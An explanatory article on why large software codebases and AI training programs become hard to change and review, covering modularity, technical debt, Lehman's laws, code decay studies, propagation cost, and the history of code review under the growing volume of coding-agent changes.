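# How large AI codebases and models become hard to maintain and review

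## What codebases, pull requests and trained models are

A codebase is all the source code, configuration and tests that programmers use to build a software system. Source code is a set of written instructions that a person can read and a computer can carry out. Configuration is its settings, and tests are small programs that check whether the rest still works. Codebases usually grow for as long as people use them. As they grow, they tend to become harder to change without breaking something, and harder for any one person to check. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also include a trained model, which nobody wrote line by line.

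The main safeguard is code review, in which a person or program other than the author examines each proposed change. The practice grew out of formal inspection meetings in the 1970s. It is now under strain because coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run code and submit changes with little step-by-step direction) write most of the code at some AI labs, and people have to decide what to accept.

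The example here is a small program that trains a language model. It reads a large collection of documents, cuts the text into short pieces (tokens), and adjusts a model until the model predicts the next token well.

### One change, from edit to release

Suppose an engineer notices that many of the training documents are scraps of website menus. She decides to drop every document shorter than 50 words, which takes three lines of code.

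She does not edit the shared code directly. GitHub's *About pull requests*, a guide from the site where many projects keep their code, sets out the usual stages. She makes a branch, a separate copy where her work affects nobody else. She edits the file there and commits the edit, which saves it to the branch's history. Then she opens a pull request: a proposed change that she submits for checking before it joins the shared code. To accept it into the shared code is to merge it. (Engineers at Meta call a pull request a "diff" and say "land" for merge. Elsewhere a diff is the display of the lines that a change adds and removes.)

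Opening the pull request starts the automated tests. One gives the program ten sample documents and checks which ones it returns. Another trains a tiny model for a few minutes and checks that the loss, a measure of its prediction error, still falls. *torchtitan*'s developers, who maintain an open program for training large models, also check that the loss converges correctly under various training techniques.

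The tests pass. A colleague then reads the diff and asks how the program counts words. It counts the spaces between them, but written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program would treat a long Chinese article as a single word and discard it. The tests could not catch this because every sample document was in English. The engineer changes the rule to one that works without spaces and adds a Chinese document to the tests, and the tests run again.

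Her colleague can now approve the change. What an approval means varies between organisations. Google describes its own practice in a book chapter. By default, one other engineer must mark the change "looks good to me" to confirm that the code does what its author claims and is understandable. An owner of that part of the codebase must also agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language must approve the style. One person can often fill all these roles. Google considers whether others will understand the code over time more important than catching errors, because people read code far more often than they write it.

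After approval, the team merges the change, though some tools do this automatically once the required reviews and tests are in place. The last step is release, when the team hands a version to its users. Many teams prepare releases on a separate branch with tighter rules. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) studied open-source projects in which only high-priority fixes could enter that branch after a release. For a training program, the team may also release a model, which it produces by running the merged code, perhaps for weeks. If the word filter had been merged as the engineer first wrote it, the team might have noticed the mistake only when the trained model wrote poor Chinese.

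### Modules, interfaces and debt

The filter took three lines because the code that loads documents is all in one place. That code is a module, a part of a program that people can work on separately from the rest. Other modules in the training program turn text into tokens, define the model and run the training loop. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as a responsibility that a designer assigns, which need not match a single block of code.

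The training loop needs only the next batch of tokens from the loader. The loader's interface specifies how other parts of the code may request a batch and what form the batch takes. It hides how the loader stores tokens on disk. Programmers call this hiding encapsulation, and they use it so that they can change the inner workings of one part without breaking others.

Suppose the loader stores each token as a 16-bit number, which allows 65,536 different values, and the team later moves to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If only the loader opens the stored files, the team only has to rewrite the loader. If the training loop, the evaluation script and a statistics tool also open those files directly, the team must find and rewrite all of them, and any it misses may misread the data without an error message. Coupling is the degree to which changing one part of a program forces or risks changes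 in others, and it is much higher when all four parts read the files directly.

Parnas showed the same effect with two designs for a small indexing program. The conventional design gave each processing step its own module, so changing how the program held text in memory meant changing every module. The alternative confined that decision to one module, so only that module had to change. Both designs would work, and the finished programs could even be identical when running. But they differed in how easily people could change or understand the program, which is one reason why testing a codebase's behaviour is of little use for predicting how easy it will be to maintain.

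The evaluation script may open the files directly because someone needed results quickly, and copying twenty lines was faster than extending the loader's interface. Technical debt is the extra work that a quick or poor design choice creates later. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on financial software, introduced the metaphor. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if programmers repaid it promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." In the training program, the interest is a second edit every time the file format changes. Enough such debt lowers maintainability, which is how easily people can understand, correct and extend the code.

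### Code and weights

Running the training program produces a large set of numbers rather than code. These numbers, called weights, determine how the finished model behaves. They start out mostly random, and the program adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to improve the model's predictions.

*nanochat* is a compact chatbot-training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat*, a blog post about the release, that the program is around 8,000 lines long. One person could read all of it in a 40-hour week at 200 lines an hour, the pace beyond which McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty. Running one of the program's scripts on 38 billion tokens, which took about 33 hours and cost about $800, produced a model with 1.9 billion parameters (here, its weights). Reading the weights at one per second would take sixty years and teach the reader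 almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning that a person could check.

A pull request for the word filter therefore shows three changed lines, but retraining the model changes practically every weight, and those changes don't reveal the missing Chinese documents. Engineers correct code by editing it, but they correct a model mostly by changing the data or the training code, retraining, and judging the result by how it behaves.

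Training code is not always as tidy as *nanochat*. Training the largest models means coordinating thousands of processors, and *TorchTitan*, a paper about the training program of the same name, described the existing software for this as complex, scattered across several libraries and cumbersome to maintain.

### Complex, hard to change, hard to review

Code can be complex, hard to change or hard to review, and programmers tend to call all three "complex". Complex code has many parts or paths of logic that interact. Code is hard to change when much else depends on it, and hard to review when someone other than the author can't easily tell whether it is right. The training program can have any one of these problems without the others.

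The routine that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly on a graphics processor may run to hundreds of intricate lines, yet it causes little trouble. Its interface is narrow, so a team can replace the whole routine without changing any other code, and a reviewer can compare its answers with those of a slow, five-line version.

The number that marks the end of a document takes up one line of code, and any reviewer can see what it does. But every stored file and every trained model relies on it, so changing it would mean converting the data and retraining the models.

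Another line in the pull request drops any document whose quality score is below 0.3. The line is simple and takes seconds to change, but a reviewer can't tell from the diff whether 0.3 is the right threshold. They would need to know where the score came from and which documents the rule removes, and might have to train two models to see its effect.

Research on how people understand code supports keeping these conditions apart, because a low complexity score is weak evidence that anyone can review the code. The standard measures of complexity count structural features. Cyclomatic complexity, the best known, counts the independent paths through a piece of code and goes up by roughly one with every "if". According to *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025), Lavazza and colleagues tried to predict from such measures how long people take to understand code, and their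 predictions were off by about 30% on average. In a study of brain activity by Peitek and colleagues, as summarised in *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), complex algorithms took more mental effort even when they consisted of simple constructs and so scored low. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) gives a likely reason: a developer may follow every line of simple code and still be unable to infer its purpose.

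### Coverage, depth and comprehension

Whether oversight keeps pace with a growing codebase depends on the measure. The easiest measure to obtain is review coverage, the share of merged changes that received any review, because the tools record who approved what. Someone still has to decide who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' pull requests on GitHub get independent review more often than people's if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author.

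Review depth is how thoroughly someone examined a change, not whether they approved it. Nobody records attention directly, so researchers infer it from other data. McIntosh and colleagues counted changes that only their own author had approved, changes that passed review at more than 200 lines an hour, and changes that drew no discussion.

Their data show why review coverage alone is a poor guide to defects. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, about 90% of the 1,339 components had full coverage. Defects came to light after release in about 18% of the fully covered components (222) and 23% of the others (32), and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. After they allowed for other factors, such as earlier defects, coverage helped to explain defects in two of the four releases they examined. Among fully covered components, a lack of review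 discussion was associated with more defects in all three releases where they could test this.

Comprehension is how well at least one responsible person understands how a part works and why. Carefully reviewing each change usually helps, but it does not guarantee that anyone understands the whole. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from programmers' blog and forum posts, but have not tested it. They propose that shallow review erodes comprehension, and that comprehension can erode even under attentive review if reviewers look only at design and intent. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) also distinguish poor design from lost understanding. They write that code can be short, readable and apparently correct while no identifiable person understands the decisions behind it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for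 code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, modify and maintain it safely.

Comprehension leaves the least evidence. A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggests testing it directly every three months by picking the files that change most often, finding out which of them AI wrote, and checking whether two engineers can explain each one.

The three measures can easily diverge. Suppose one engineer reviews every change to the training program and has ten hours a week to do so. In January her colleagues write the code themselves, but by July they are using coding agents.

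| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per week | 20 | 100 |
| Lines in a typical change | 100 | 200 |
| Hours of review per week | 10 | 10 |
| Review coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Time per change | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reading pace, lines per hour | 200 | 2,000 |
| Modules that someone on the team can explain | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If the word filter arrives in July, she has six minutes to review it. The code is neat and the tests pass, so she approves it, and the filter removes the Chinese documents from the training data. The project's history shows an approved change, as it would have in January.

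The numbers in the table are invented, but programmers report the same problems. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely used. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 24% said that at least half the time the author of a change could not explain or justify it.

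## Why large programs become harder to change, 1968–2006

Programs that nobody could safely change were a problem long before coding agents. Lehman recalled in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that a 1968 study of how people produce software led him to a long investigation of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's large computers. Dividing programs into modules was already the standard advice, yet Parnas observed in 1972 that the systems people usually cited as problems were highly modular. If so, having modules was not enough, and it mattered how a designer divided the program into them.

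### Parnas's two designs

Parnas's indexing program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and lets a reader look up each one by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so "Large program development" also yields "program development large" and "development large program". The program then prints all these rotations in alphabetical order.

In the conventional design, an input module packs the text into memory, a second module makes a table showing where each rotation starts, a third sorts the table, a fourth prints the result, and a master module runs the others in turn. The modules share the stored text and tables, so their programmers must know exactly how that data is laid out.

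The alternative adds a module that stores the lines, and only its author needs to know how it arranges them in memory. Other modules call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word of line 40. The rotation module offers similar functions, so the rest of the program can treat the rotations as ordinary stored lines, even if the module computes them only on request.

Parnas then listed five design decisions that programmers might well want to change.

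| Decision that changes | Modules to edit, conventional design | Modules to edit, alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All five | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All five | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotations, not the rotations themselves | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
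| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Making each change once would take 16 module edits in the conventional design and 5 in the alternative. The alternative follows a principle Parnas called information hiding, in which each module hides one design decision from the others. He thought that dividing a program by its processing steps, as on a flowchart, worked for programs of up to about 5,000 to 10,000 instructions but not for much larger ones.

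Parnas expected two other benefits. Separate groups could start work sooner, because they had to agree only on function names and parameters, not on the layout of shared tables. People could also study one module at a time. In the conventional design, someone reading the output module needs to know something about the input, rotation and sorting modules too. Parnas described this second benefit as his subjective judgement.

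Information hiding can slow a program because the alternative design makes many more calls between modules, although a tool can prevent the slowdown by inserting the called code directly. A designer can also easily reveal too much by accident. Parnas found that he had specified the order in which the rotation module lists its rotations, even though no other module needed to know it. This ruled out a version that would have produced them in alphabetical order and needed no separate sorting step.

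This argument rests on one example rather than on measurement. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas chose the five changes himself. A change he had not foreseen might affect as many modules in the alternative design as in the first.

### Lehman's laws and the growth of Linux

In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied a program through its release records. They proposed several "laws", two of which matter most here. Under the law of continuing change, people keep changing a system in use until they judge it cheaper to freeze it and build a new one. Under the law of increasing entropy, which Lehman later called increasing complexity, a system's structure becomes more disordered over time unless someone works specifically to prevent it.

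Belady and Lehman thought that changing a program inevitably damages its structure. Programmers have to make changes because users want new functions, manufacturers bring out new hardware, and faults need repair. Godfrey (2013) explains that Lehman had in mind programs embedded in the real world. Programs that only have to satisfy a fixed specification do not face the same pressure to change.

The evidence came from 21 releases of OS/360. The system grew by about 200 modules per release. Its programmers handled about 11 modules a day, a rate that stayed nearly constant despite major changes in methods, tools and staffing. But the share of modules they had to handle for each release rose from about 14% at the start of the series to about 67% at the twenty-first release, according to the curve Belady and Lehman fitted to the data. The time between releases also lengthened.

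The organisation also seemed to have a limit on how much it could add in one release. Net growth stayed below about 400 modules in all but three releases. One of the three needed an unplanned clean-up release. The other two had serious delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them the system split into at least two separate systems.

Belady and Lehman suggested how maintenance itself could make programs harder to change. When programmers worked faster, they handled a larger share of the modules, and Belady and Lehman inferred that teams under pressure were removing the symptoms of faults and leaving the causes. They also built a simple model in which each round of repairs leaves some old faults in place and introduces some new ones, so the number of possible histories for a fault doubles with every round. By the seventh stage there are 64 kinds of fault, even if the total number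 of faults has not changed, and anyone repairing one may need to know which earlier repairs produced it.

The weak point is Belady and Lehman's measure of complexity, the share of modules handled in a release, which also depends on how much IBM decided to include. If IBM put more into later releases, the curve could look the same without any decline in structure. Belady and Lehman called the definition "clearly inadequate" but kept it because they had data for no other.

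Lehman and the computer scientist Władysław Turski later made the idea easier to test. If complexity hinders new work, growth should slow as a system gets larger. In their inverse-square model, a system that has doubled in size adds a quarter as much in its next release as it did at its original size.

Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, tested this in 2000 on Linux, a free operating system that hundreds of programmers were developing together over the internet. They measured 96 versions of its kernel, the central program, from March 1994 to January 2000. They expected growth to slow, particularly since volunteers had little reason to do dull work such as restructuring. It sped up. If *d* is the number of days since version 1.0, this formula closely fits the number of lines in the development versions, leaving out comments and blank lines:

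lines = 0.21*d*² + 252*d* + 90,055

The slope of that curve is about 250 lines a day at the start and about 1,100 a day by January 2000.

The explanation is largely that Linux grew mainly by adding parts that little else relied on, much as Parnas would have advised. More than 60% of the kernel was drivers, each of which translates standard requests into commands for a particular device. A driver can be long and intricate, but it depends little on other drivers. Much of the remaining code supported different kinds of processor, with separate code for each, and the core was small. Any one working copy was likely to use only 15% to 50% of the source files.

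Linux is good evidence against the prediction that growth must slow, but not against the law of increasing complexity. Godfrey and Tu measured size and had no detailed change logs, so they couldn't tell whether a typical change had become harder. Some of the old drivers were hardly maintained. The project had also grown from one programmer to more than 300 credited contributors, and more people can write more code even if each finds the work harder.

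Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied a wider set of open-source programs and found that accelerating growth like Linux's was exceptional, while many programs grew linearly. Neamtiu (2011) tested all eight laws that Lehman eventually proposed and could confirm only continuing change and continuing growth. The law of increasing complexity is hard to test fairly because it makes an exception for programs that people work to keep in good order. If a program stays in good order, a defender of the law can always reply that someone must have done that work.

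### Signs of decay in a telephone system

Some commercial systems did have the logs that Godfrey and Tu lacked. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) draws on more than fifteen years of them for the software in a telephone switch, which connects calls. The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The paper examines one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files. Developers had made about 130,000 edits to individual files in this subsystem and grouped them into about 27,000 modification requests, which are roughly equivalent to today's pull requests.

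Eick and colleagues considered code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result. Decayed code can still work correctly. It can even become more valuable, because the changes that damage its structure also add features that customers want. For example, the original designers of the switch assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place. Mobile phones made that assumption false, and the code to support them had to violate the design.

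The clearest sign of decay was the rising share of modification requests that touched more than one file, from less than 2% in 1989 to more than 5% by 1996. The researchers also mapped the modules, placing two close together if developers often changed both in the same request. In 1988 the map showed two distinct clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between them, relative to their own spread, fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989 and 3.6 in 1996, by which time they were no longer visibly separate. Developers were now often changing together parts that the original designers had meant to keep independent.

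Eick and colleagues acknowledged that some of the rise may reflect the subsystem's growth. The rise was steep, but it started from a low base, and even in 1996 about 95% of requests touched only one file.

They then tried to predict which modules would need the most fault repairs over a two-year period. The best predictor was a module's history of changes, with large and recent changes counting most. In the fitted model, a change loses about half its weight each year. After they accounted for this history, the prediction did not improve when they added a module's size or the standard measures of its complexity, which were almost interchangeable with size in their data. A complex module that is rarely changed may therefore need fewer repairs than a simple one edited every week.

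The same analysis raised a difficulty for the decay argument, because modules that developers often changed along with many others did not have more faults than their own histories predicted. The merging of the clusters may have done no harm, but Eick and colleagues thought it more likely that large changes also tend to be widespread, so the size of a change hid the effect of its spread.

Their evidence on effort was thinner, because the company recorded working hours only for whole features, such as call waiting, and the researchers had data for 54 of them. Features whose changes touched more files took more effort, but the model accounted for only 38% of the variation. The model also predicted less work for features with more separate edits, an odd result that the researchers traced to about five cases. The study is persuasive that the subsystem's boundaries weakened, but much less persuasive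 about how much effort this added. Eick and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence of "dramatic, widespread decay". The product was fifteen years old, and developers were still adding features to it.

### The debt metaphor and its limits

Although the telephone company's assumption that telephones stay in one place was not a shortcut, some decay does begin with one. Cunningham had this kind of decay in mind when he compared unfinished code to debt in 1992. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a talk he recorded in 2009, he said he had needed a way to explain why his team was refactoring its financial software, which means rewriting code to improve its structure without changing its behaviour.

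Cunningham's original report largely defended starting to program before the design is complete. Programmers then usually worked out a program in detail before writing it, which he likened to paying for everything up front. His team started from a working prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times as it learned more. This was practical partly because the team was small and every member had at least a general knowledge of all four megabytes of source code. Cunningham feared that without the rewriting, the program would become "unmasterable". Programmers would then specialise in small areas, and the product would eventually become too rigid to change.

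People soon used the term more broadly. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article for practising programmers, applies it to many kinds of compromise besides shipping first-attempt code, and engineers have since described forms specific to trained models. The term explains less as its meaning widens. For example, calling the telephone assumption a debt suggests that the designers chose to put off a problem, when they had only failed to foresee it.

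Bad code differs from a loan in other ways. Nobody can say in advance how much extra work a poor interface will cause, whereas a borrower knows the sum and the interest rate. Bad code also causes little extra work until someone has to change it or work around it, while interest on a loan falls due regardless. That fits the telephone data, where trouble followed recent changes. The person who takes the shortcut also often leaves the extra work to someone else.

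Fowler argues in *Technical Debt* that poor code speeds up delivery only briefly and starts to slow teams down within weeks, not months. If he is right, a team that accepts messy code to meet a deadline six months away will probably finish later than if it had kept the code clean. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it weakens the usual excuse for technical debt, which is that it saves time.

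### Propagation cost

Neither the debt metaphor nor Lehman's laws can tell a programmer how tightly a particular codebase is coupled. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used a measure called propagation cost: the share of module pairs in which a change to one can reach the other, directly or through other modules. (They treated each source file as a unit.)

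The calculation starts with a square table that has a row and a column for every module. A mark means that the row's module depends directly on the column's. Multiplying the table by itself gives the dependencies that take two steps, as when A uses B and B uses C, and further multiplication gives longer ones. The propagation cost is the share of cells that have a mark once no new dependencies appear.

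In a one-way chain of six modules, A depends on B, B on C, and so on to F. A change to F can affect all six modules, a change to E can affect five, and a change to A affects only A. If each module counts as affecting itself, changes can spread across 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 of the 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs, or 58%.

Now a programmer working on F needs a value that A already holds and adds one line to fetch it. This makes F depend on A, which turns the chain into a loop, so a change to any module can affect every other. The count rises from 21 pairs to all 36.

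Suppose instead that A, B, C, D and E each depend only on F. A change to F can still reach all six, but a change to any of the others affects only the part changed. That gives 6 + 5 = 11 of the 36 possible pairs, or 31%. This hub and the chain both have five direct links, so counting those links would not distinguish them.

The gap widens as a program grows. The last column applies the same arithmetic to 100 modules.

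| Arrangement | Links among six modules | Pairs reached, of 36 | Propagation cost, six modules | Propagation cost, 100 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules that depend only on a hub | 5 | 11 | 31% | 2% |
| One-way chain | 5 | 21 | 58% | 51% |
| Chain closed into a loop | 6 | 36 | 100% | 100% |

Linux's drivers resemble the hub arrangement, which helps to explain how the kernel could add so many of them without becoming too hard to change. But programmers must be very careful with the hub, since a change to its interface can affect everything.

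Propagation cost measures how much of a program a change could affect. The actual effect is usually smaller because encapsulation stops many changes at a module's interface. The measure also gives harmless and dangerous dependencies the same weight. It is most useful as a warning about a program's structure and is a poor guide to how much work any one change will take.

MacCormack and colleagues used the measure to compare Linux with Mozilla, a web browser that the company Netscape had developed privately before releasing the code. They chose versions with similar numbers of source files, because the measure is sensitive to size. Linux was significantly more modular than the first public version of Mozilla. One possible reason is that people in one company can ask a colleague how a module works and write code that relies on the answer, while scattered volunteers need parts that they can understand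 alone. But a comparison of two programs can't establish the reason, particularly when one is an operating system and the other a browser.

Mozilla's later redesign is stronger evidence because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same program. Its developers restructured the code to make it more modular, and afterwards it was significantly more modular than before and more modular than Linux. Tight coupling was therefore not a permanent result of Mozilla's size or purpose, and developers could undo it by working directly on the structure. The version of *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* published in 2006 warns companies that opening their code to outsiders will probably fail unless the design lets newcomers take part.

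The improvement did not last in Mozilla's successor, Firefox. Almossawi (2013), in *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, found that propagation cost rose from 4% in version 1.0 to 24% in version 5.0, then levelled off. His figures are not comparable with those for Mozilla because he used a different tool and counted different types of file. On average across 23 releases, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect about 10 files directly, and more than 2,300 directly or indirectly.

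Meanwhile, the code inside Firefox's files was becoming simpler. Cyclomatic complexity per thousand lines fell slowly across the releases, and from version 3.5 the density of direct links between files fell too. A team watching only those two figures would have thought the codebase was improving. A line that turns a chain of dependencies into a loop also looks harmless in a diff, but a reviewer who knows the intended boundaries can reject it with far less effort than a later redesign would take.

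## How code review came to protect module boundaries, 1976–2024

Programmers first adopted formal code review to find errors. As reviews later became shorter and more frequent, reviewers also started to question how a change fitted the design.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure that teams at IBM had been using for about three years. Four people usually took part: a moderator (preferably from another project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. They inspected the design before anyone wrote the code and the code before anyone tested it.

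Each team member first studied the material alone. At the meeting, one person, usually the programmer, explained the work aloud, covering every branch of the logic at least once, while the others used checklists to look for errors. The moderator recorded the errors and later made sure someone had fixed them. If the fixes affected more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Inspections were slow. At Fagan's rates for operating-system code, 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, four people would spend about 59 hours between them on a thousand lines, before fixing anything. But fixing an error late in a project cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early. In a program for the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines and the programmers' own tests found 8 more. Nobody found any others in later testing or in six months of use.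 The project took 46.5 days of programmers' time, including the meetings, against a forecast of 62. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small program, and Fagan compared it with a forecast rather than with a similar project without inspections.

Fagan told teams to look only for errors and not to discuss other designs. Module boundaries mattered because errors occurred there. One checklist had inspectors check whether each call to another module passed the right values, and Fagan suggested inviting the programmers of connected modules if the code had many interfaces. An inspection could therefore establish that two modules worked together correctly, but inspectors were not supposed to discuss whether the modules should depend on each other.

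Meetings were also hard to arrange. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, cite an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time in a traditional inspection. Volunteers scattered around the world could hardly meet at all. According to Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, most large open-source projects relied until the late 2000s on patches, which are files listing the lines a change would add and remove. The author sent a patch to a mailing list or posted it on an issue tracker, other members asked for improvements, and a core developer added it to the codebase when it was good enough. *Open source software peer review practices*, a study of the Apache web server, describes early and frequent reviews of small, complete changes by a few experts who chose what to review.

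Reviewing by email let people work at different times and comment while a change was still small. But projects no longer had a guarantee that several prepared reviewers would go through every branch in the code. They also lost the separate design inspection, because reviewers now mostly saw changes to existing code.

Review tools and pull requests restored some of the structure. They keep the diff, the discussion and the approvals in one place, and a team can set them to block a merge until it meets certain conditions. Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) studied 291 projects that used pull requests and found that the projects handled contributions quickly and that few rejections were for technical reasons. One drawback is that a pull request may reach only the reviewers its author picks, whereas a mailing list sends a patch to every subscriber. Some of the Microsoft developers whom Bacchelli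 and Bird interviewed got around this by adding their team's email address as an optional reviewer.

By 2013, very different organisations had arrived at similar review habits. Rigby and Bird's *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* compared projects led by Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD with older inspection data. In the newer projects, people reviewed small changes quickly, before merging them, and used review to solve problems together as well as find defects. This departed from Fagan's rule and meant a reviewer could reply that a change worked but belonged in a different module.

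### How a pull request protects a boundary

In the training program described earlier, only the loader should open the stored token files. Suppose that, to speed up the evaluation script, an engineer writes a pull request that makes it open those files directly. The change works, but it makes the script depend on the file format.

She keeps the pull request to 30 lines, so a reviewer will probably notice the one that opens the files. It would be easy to miss among 3,000 lines of general tidying. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes got larger, and Google strongly encourages its developers to make small changes.

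The review tool then works out who has to approve the change. As at Google, each directory has named owners, and one of them must approve any change to its files. Google's tool suggests the smallest group of reviewers who can approve all the files in a change. This engineer has edited only the evaluation script, so the tool requests approval from that script's owner, who may be glad of the extra speed. The weakness is that the loader's owner may never hear about the change.

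A limit on dependencies can close this gap. The team keeps a list of which modules may use which, and an automated check compares every pull request with the list. If the script imports the loader's private storage code, the check fails. Google's teams can write checks for their own projects' rules, and a developer must explicitly override a failed check before committing the change. A check can also add a mailing list to the review, which would alert the loader's owners. But a check can only enforce rules written in a form a program can test. If the engineer's script opens the files directly, without importing anything from the loader, it will pass a check that covers only imports.

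Automated tests help mainly when someone changes the loader itself. If its tests request batches only through the interface, its owner can rewrite the storage code and rerun the same tests. A failure would probably mean that the rewrite had changed something other modules rely on. The tests do little to catch the engineer's shortcut, because the script gives the right answers until the file format changes.

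Approval is the last step of a review. McIntosh and colleagues explain that Gerrit, a review tool used by many open-source projects, can block a change until at least one reviewer has approved it and at least one person or program has tested it. Microsoft's CodeFlow recorded who had approved a change but let authors submit changes without approval.

If the loader's owner does see the pull request, the best reply is probably to offer a faster function in the loader's interface. The evaluation script can then run faster without depending on the loader's internals.

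### What reviewers look for and what they find

All of this depends on reviewers noticing design problems. Bacchelli and Bird studied what reviewers at Microsoft noticed. They observed and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Finding defects was the main reason 44% of the programmers did reviews, and some managers expected reviews to catch design errors. Yet only 78 of the review comments (14%) were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned fairly simple logic mistakes and only 6 concerned high-level problems.

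Bacchelli and Bird suggest that reviewers often did not understand the code well enough to say more. Among the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was mostly deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. This is a good reason to send a change to an owner and not just to whoever is free.

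The comment count probably understates what the reviews achieved. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which left out any defect that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed without replying. Reviewers also often asked authors about changes in person, and the tool did not record those conversations.

McIntosh and colleagues found that review coverage alone was a poor guide to defects after release. They also used statistical models to estimate how many more defects are associated with weak review. They studied Qt and two imaging toolkits, counting the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release.

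For one release of Qt, their model predicted at least one defect in an otherwise typical component if fewer than 60% of its changes had gone through review. It predicted five additional defects if at least 84% of the changes had been approved only by their own authors. These figures are approximate because the researchers rounded every fractional prediction up to a whole number, so 0.1 defects became one. Their models accounted for 19% to 44% of the variation in defects.

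It is also hard to separate the effects of poor review from the effects of whatever caused it. Qt's code for serial ports had many defects, and at most 10% of the changes to each of its nine components had gone through review. Much of that code began in an experimental area where the project enforced review only loosely. Experimental code may well have more defects even if people review it carefully.

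Another of their results supports the use of owners. In every model, components tended to have more defects if they had more contributors who had each made less than 5% of the changes. Occasional contributors may not know what the rest of the module assumes, and an owner who reads their changes could tell them. The researchers did not test whether owners' approval prevents the defects, but McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues also found a link between reviewers' expertise and software quality in a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*.

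The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main reason was to make code understandable. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, analysed about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016. They also interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 who had recently submitted a change. The table compares their figures with those that Rigby and Bird collected elsewhere.

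| | Google's main codebase | Projects that Rigby and Bird studied |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines in a change | 24 | 44 at AMD, 263 at Lucent |
| Median time to approval | Under 4 hours | About 15 to 20 hours at AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft projects |
| Usual number of reviewers | 1 | 2 |

About 90% of Google's changes touched fewer than ten files, and more than 10% altered a single line. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. All 44 survey respondents thought code review at Google was valuable, although only two said the comments on their recent change had found a bug. The number of files developers had edited or reviewed was clearly larger than the number they had edited, so reviewing also exposed them to more of the codebase, though they may not have understood all those files.

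Most changes at Google drew no comment except the approval. In Qt, a lack of review discussion was associated with more defects. The two findings may be compatible, because Google's changes were small and automated checks dealt with many routine problems, which left less to discuss. Sadowski and colleagues measured how quickly Google reviewed code, but they did not count later defects, so their figures provide very little evidence about whether the reviews were thorough enough.

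### Many acceptable changes, one worse design

A reviewer judges a change against the current code, which already includes every earlier compromise, so a design can get much worse through changes that are each reasonable.

In a hypothetical program of 100 modules, 99 depend only on a shared hub. Its propagation cost, the share of module pairs across which a change can spread, is about 2%. Over two years, 98 pull requests each add one dependency between two of the 99 modules, because one module already has a value the other needs and fetching it takes one line. If each new dependency extends the same chain by one module, the propagation cost rises to 51%, though no single pull request adds as much as one percentage point.

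The reviewer of the sixtieth request would find it hard to refuse. The new line is short, the tests pass, and the author can point to 59 similar lines that other reviewers accepted. The diff does not show those earlier lines, so the reviewer would also have to know about them already. In the telephone software that Eick and colleagues studied, the boundary between two groups of modules similarly faded while about 95% of change requests still touched only one file.

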